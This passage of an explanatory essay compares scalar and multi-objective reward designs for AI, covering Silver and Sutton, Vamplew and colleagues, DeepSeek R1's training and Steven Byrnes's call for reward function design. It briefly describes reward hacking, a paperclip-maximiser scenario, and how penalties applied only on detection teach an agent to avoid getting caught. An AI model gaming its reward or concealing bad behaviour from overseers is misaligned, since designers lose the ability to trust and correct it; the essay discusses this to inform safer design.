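The system is optimised at two levels, for the user's satisfaction at the upper level and for whatever reward the network currently provides at the lower level. Singh and colleagues' simulations had the same structure, with fitness in place of the user's satisfaction and a built-in reward for food and water in place of the network's output. Silver and Sutton note that one can view the user's feedback as the agent's single overall reward, and the changing combination as an internal reward that helps the agent obtain it.

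They think this would also make AI safer, because people could correct a bad reward before it did much damage. For instance, an agent that made too many paperclips would lose reward once people showed concern. They add that perfect alignment is not guaranteed, so the agent's aims might still differ from what people want.

### Would several rewards make an AI safer?

Vamplew and colleagues accept that intelligence and alignment are separate questions, but they don't think a scalar reward is adequate for alignment. The pebble collector that ends up founding a company reminds them of a thought experiment in AI safety, in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up the world's resources making them. They are concerned that Silver and colleagues present the pebble collector's growing reach as a good thing.

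They propose giving the agent a vector reward, with separate numbers for its main task and for aims such as safety, obeying the law and respecting social norms. The agent also receives a *utility function*, an explicit rule for trading these off, which need not be a weighted sum. In the fitness example, the rule might be to increase exercise as much as possible without reducing sleep, which would exclude hard training however much exercise it provided.

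Vamplew and colleagues expect a multi-objective agent to have several benefits. It could adapt at once to a change in people's priorities, as the rat with separate values did when it became thirsty. It can explain a choice by describing the trade-off, for example that a slightly longer route halved the risk of hitting someone. It could also work out the best policy for each of many possible rules and let a person choose among them. In their own work on preventing harmful side effects, tuning a single-objective agent to behave safely took much more time and effort on some problems than tuning a multi-objective one. They acknowledge that learning with several objectives usually takes more computation and that the methods for it are less mature.

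A reader of Vamplew and colleagues' post agreed that designers need to give an AI a lot of information about human values, but asked what the proposal offered beyond the obvious consequences of "breaking your reward signal into several channels". Vamplew and colleagues replied that influential researchers were likely to pursue advanced AI through reinforcement learning, though they did not claim it was the best route. In that case, they said, a scalar reward would be hard to specify correctly and might not lead the agent to the best compromise, and the agent would learn nothing from it about rewards it was not currently receiving. They added that designers could treat several ethical theories as separate objectives and have the agent look for a compromise when the theories disagree.

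The reader's point is strongest when designers have left something out. If a kitchen robot has one reward for cleanliness and another for human safety, but none for the family cat, no rule for combining the two will protect the cat. Separate channels also don't make each reward accurate. DeepSeek's researchers found that too much training on a reward model for human preferences could lead to *reward hacking*, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what its designers want, so they used that reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. A model could exploit a flawed safety reward in the same way, even if that reward had its own channel.

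But an explicit rule would make the trade-offs easier to see. In R1's training, each general question came from either a helpfulness set or a safety set, and the answer received only the matching reward. The reward formula didn't set how much helpfulness the model should give up for safety when a request was both useful and dangerous, so the model had to learn a balance from the mixture of examples. With Vamplew and colleagues' method, someone would have to write the balance down, and others could object to it.

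### Borrowing rewards from the brain

Another reader of the post complained that Silver and colleagues showed little interest in what real reward signals are like. Steven Byrnes, who used the young songbird as an example against the hypothesis, made a similar complaint about the whole field in 2025. He said that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and the rest is on how to maximise it. Yet a tiny change in the reward can completely change what an agent learns. For example, AlphaZero would become superhumanly good at losing if it received +1 for losing and −1 for winning.

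Byrnes called for a field of research on *reward function design*. He worries mainly about future agents that learn chiefly by reinforcement, which he considers much harder to align than language models. He expects the wrong reward to make such an agent indifferent to whether people live or die. Even a sensible-looking reward can go wrong, since a penalty for bad behaviour that applies only when someone detects it actually punishes getting caught.

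Byrnes regards the brain as one source of ideas. People's innate rewards, which he thinks depend mainly on the hypothalamus and brainstem, lead them to feel compassion and follow social norms, at least some of the time. If neuroscientists worked out how, engineers might be able to build something similar into a machine. Byrnes has some hypotheses but says they need much more work, including maps of the connections between neurons.

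Vamplew and colleagues' case for vector rewards in AI doesn't depend on how many reward signals the brain has. Even if the brain uses only one, a machine with several could still be easier for people to check and adjust. Nor would a machine with many rewards be safe just because the brain also uses many, since people with the usual human rewards are sometimes cruel.

Byrnes's proposal depends mostly on what triggers the brain's rewards. Engineers who wanted a machine to care about people would first need to know what makes another person's distress unpleasant to see, regardless of whether the signal reaches the whole brain or only part of it. But the number of signals could matter when they tried to copy the mechanism. If compassion works only because a separate reward trains one particular circuit, as a reward for song quality seems to do in zebra finches, adding the same reward to a single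 total might not have the same effect.
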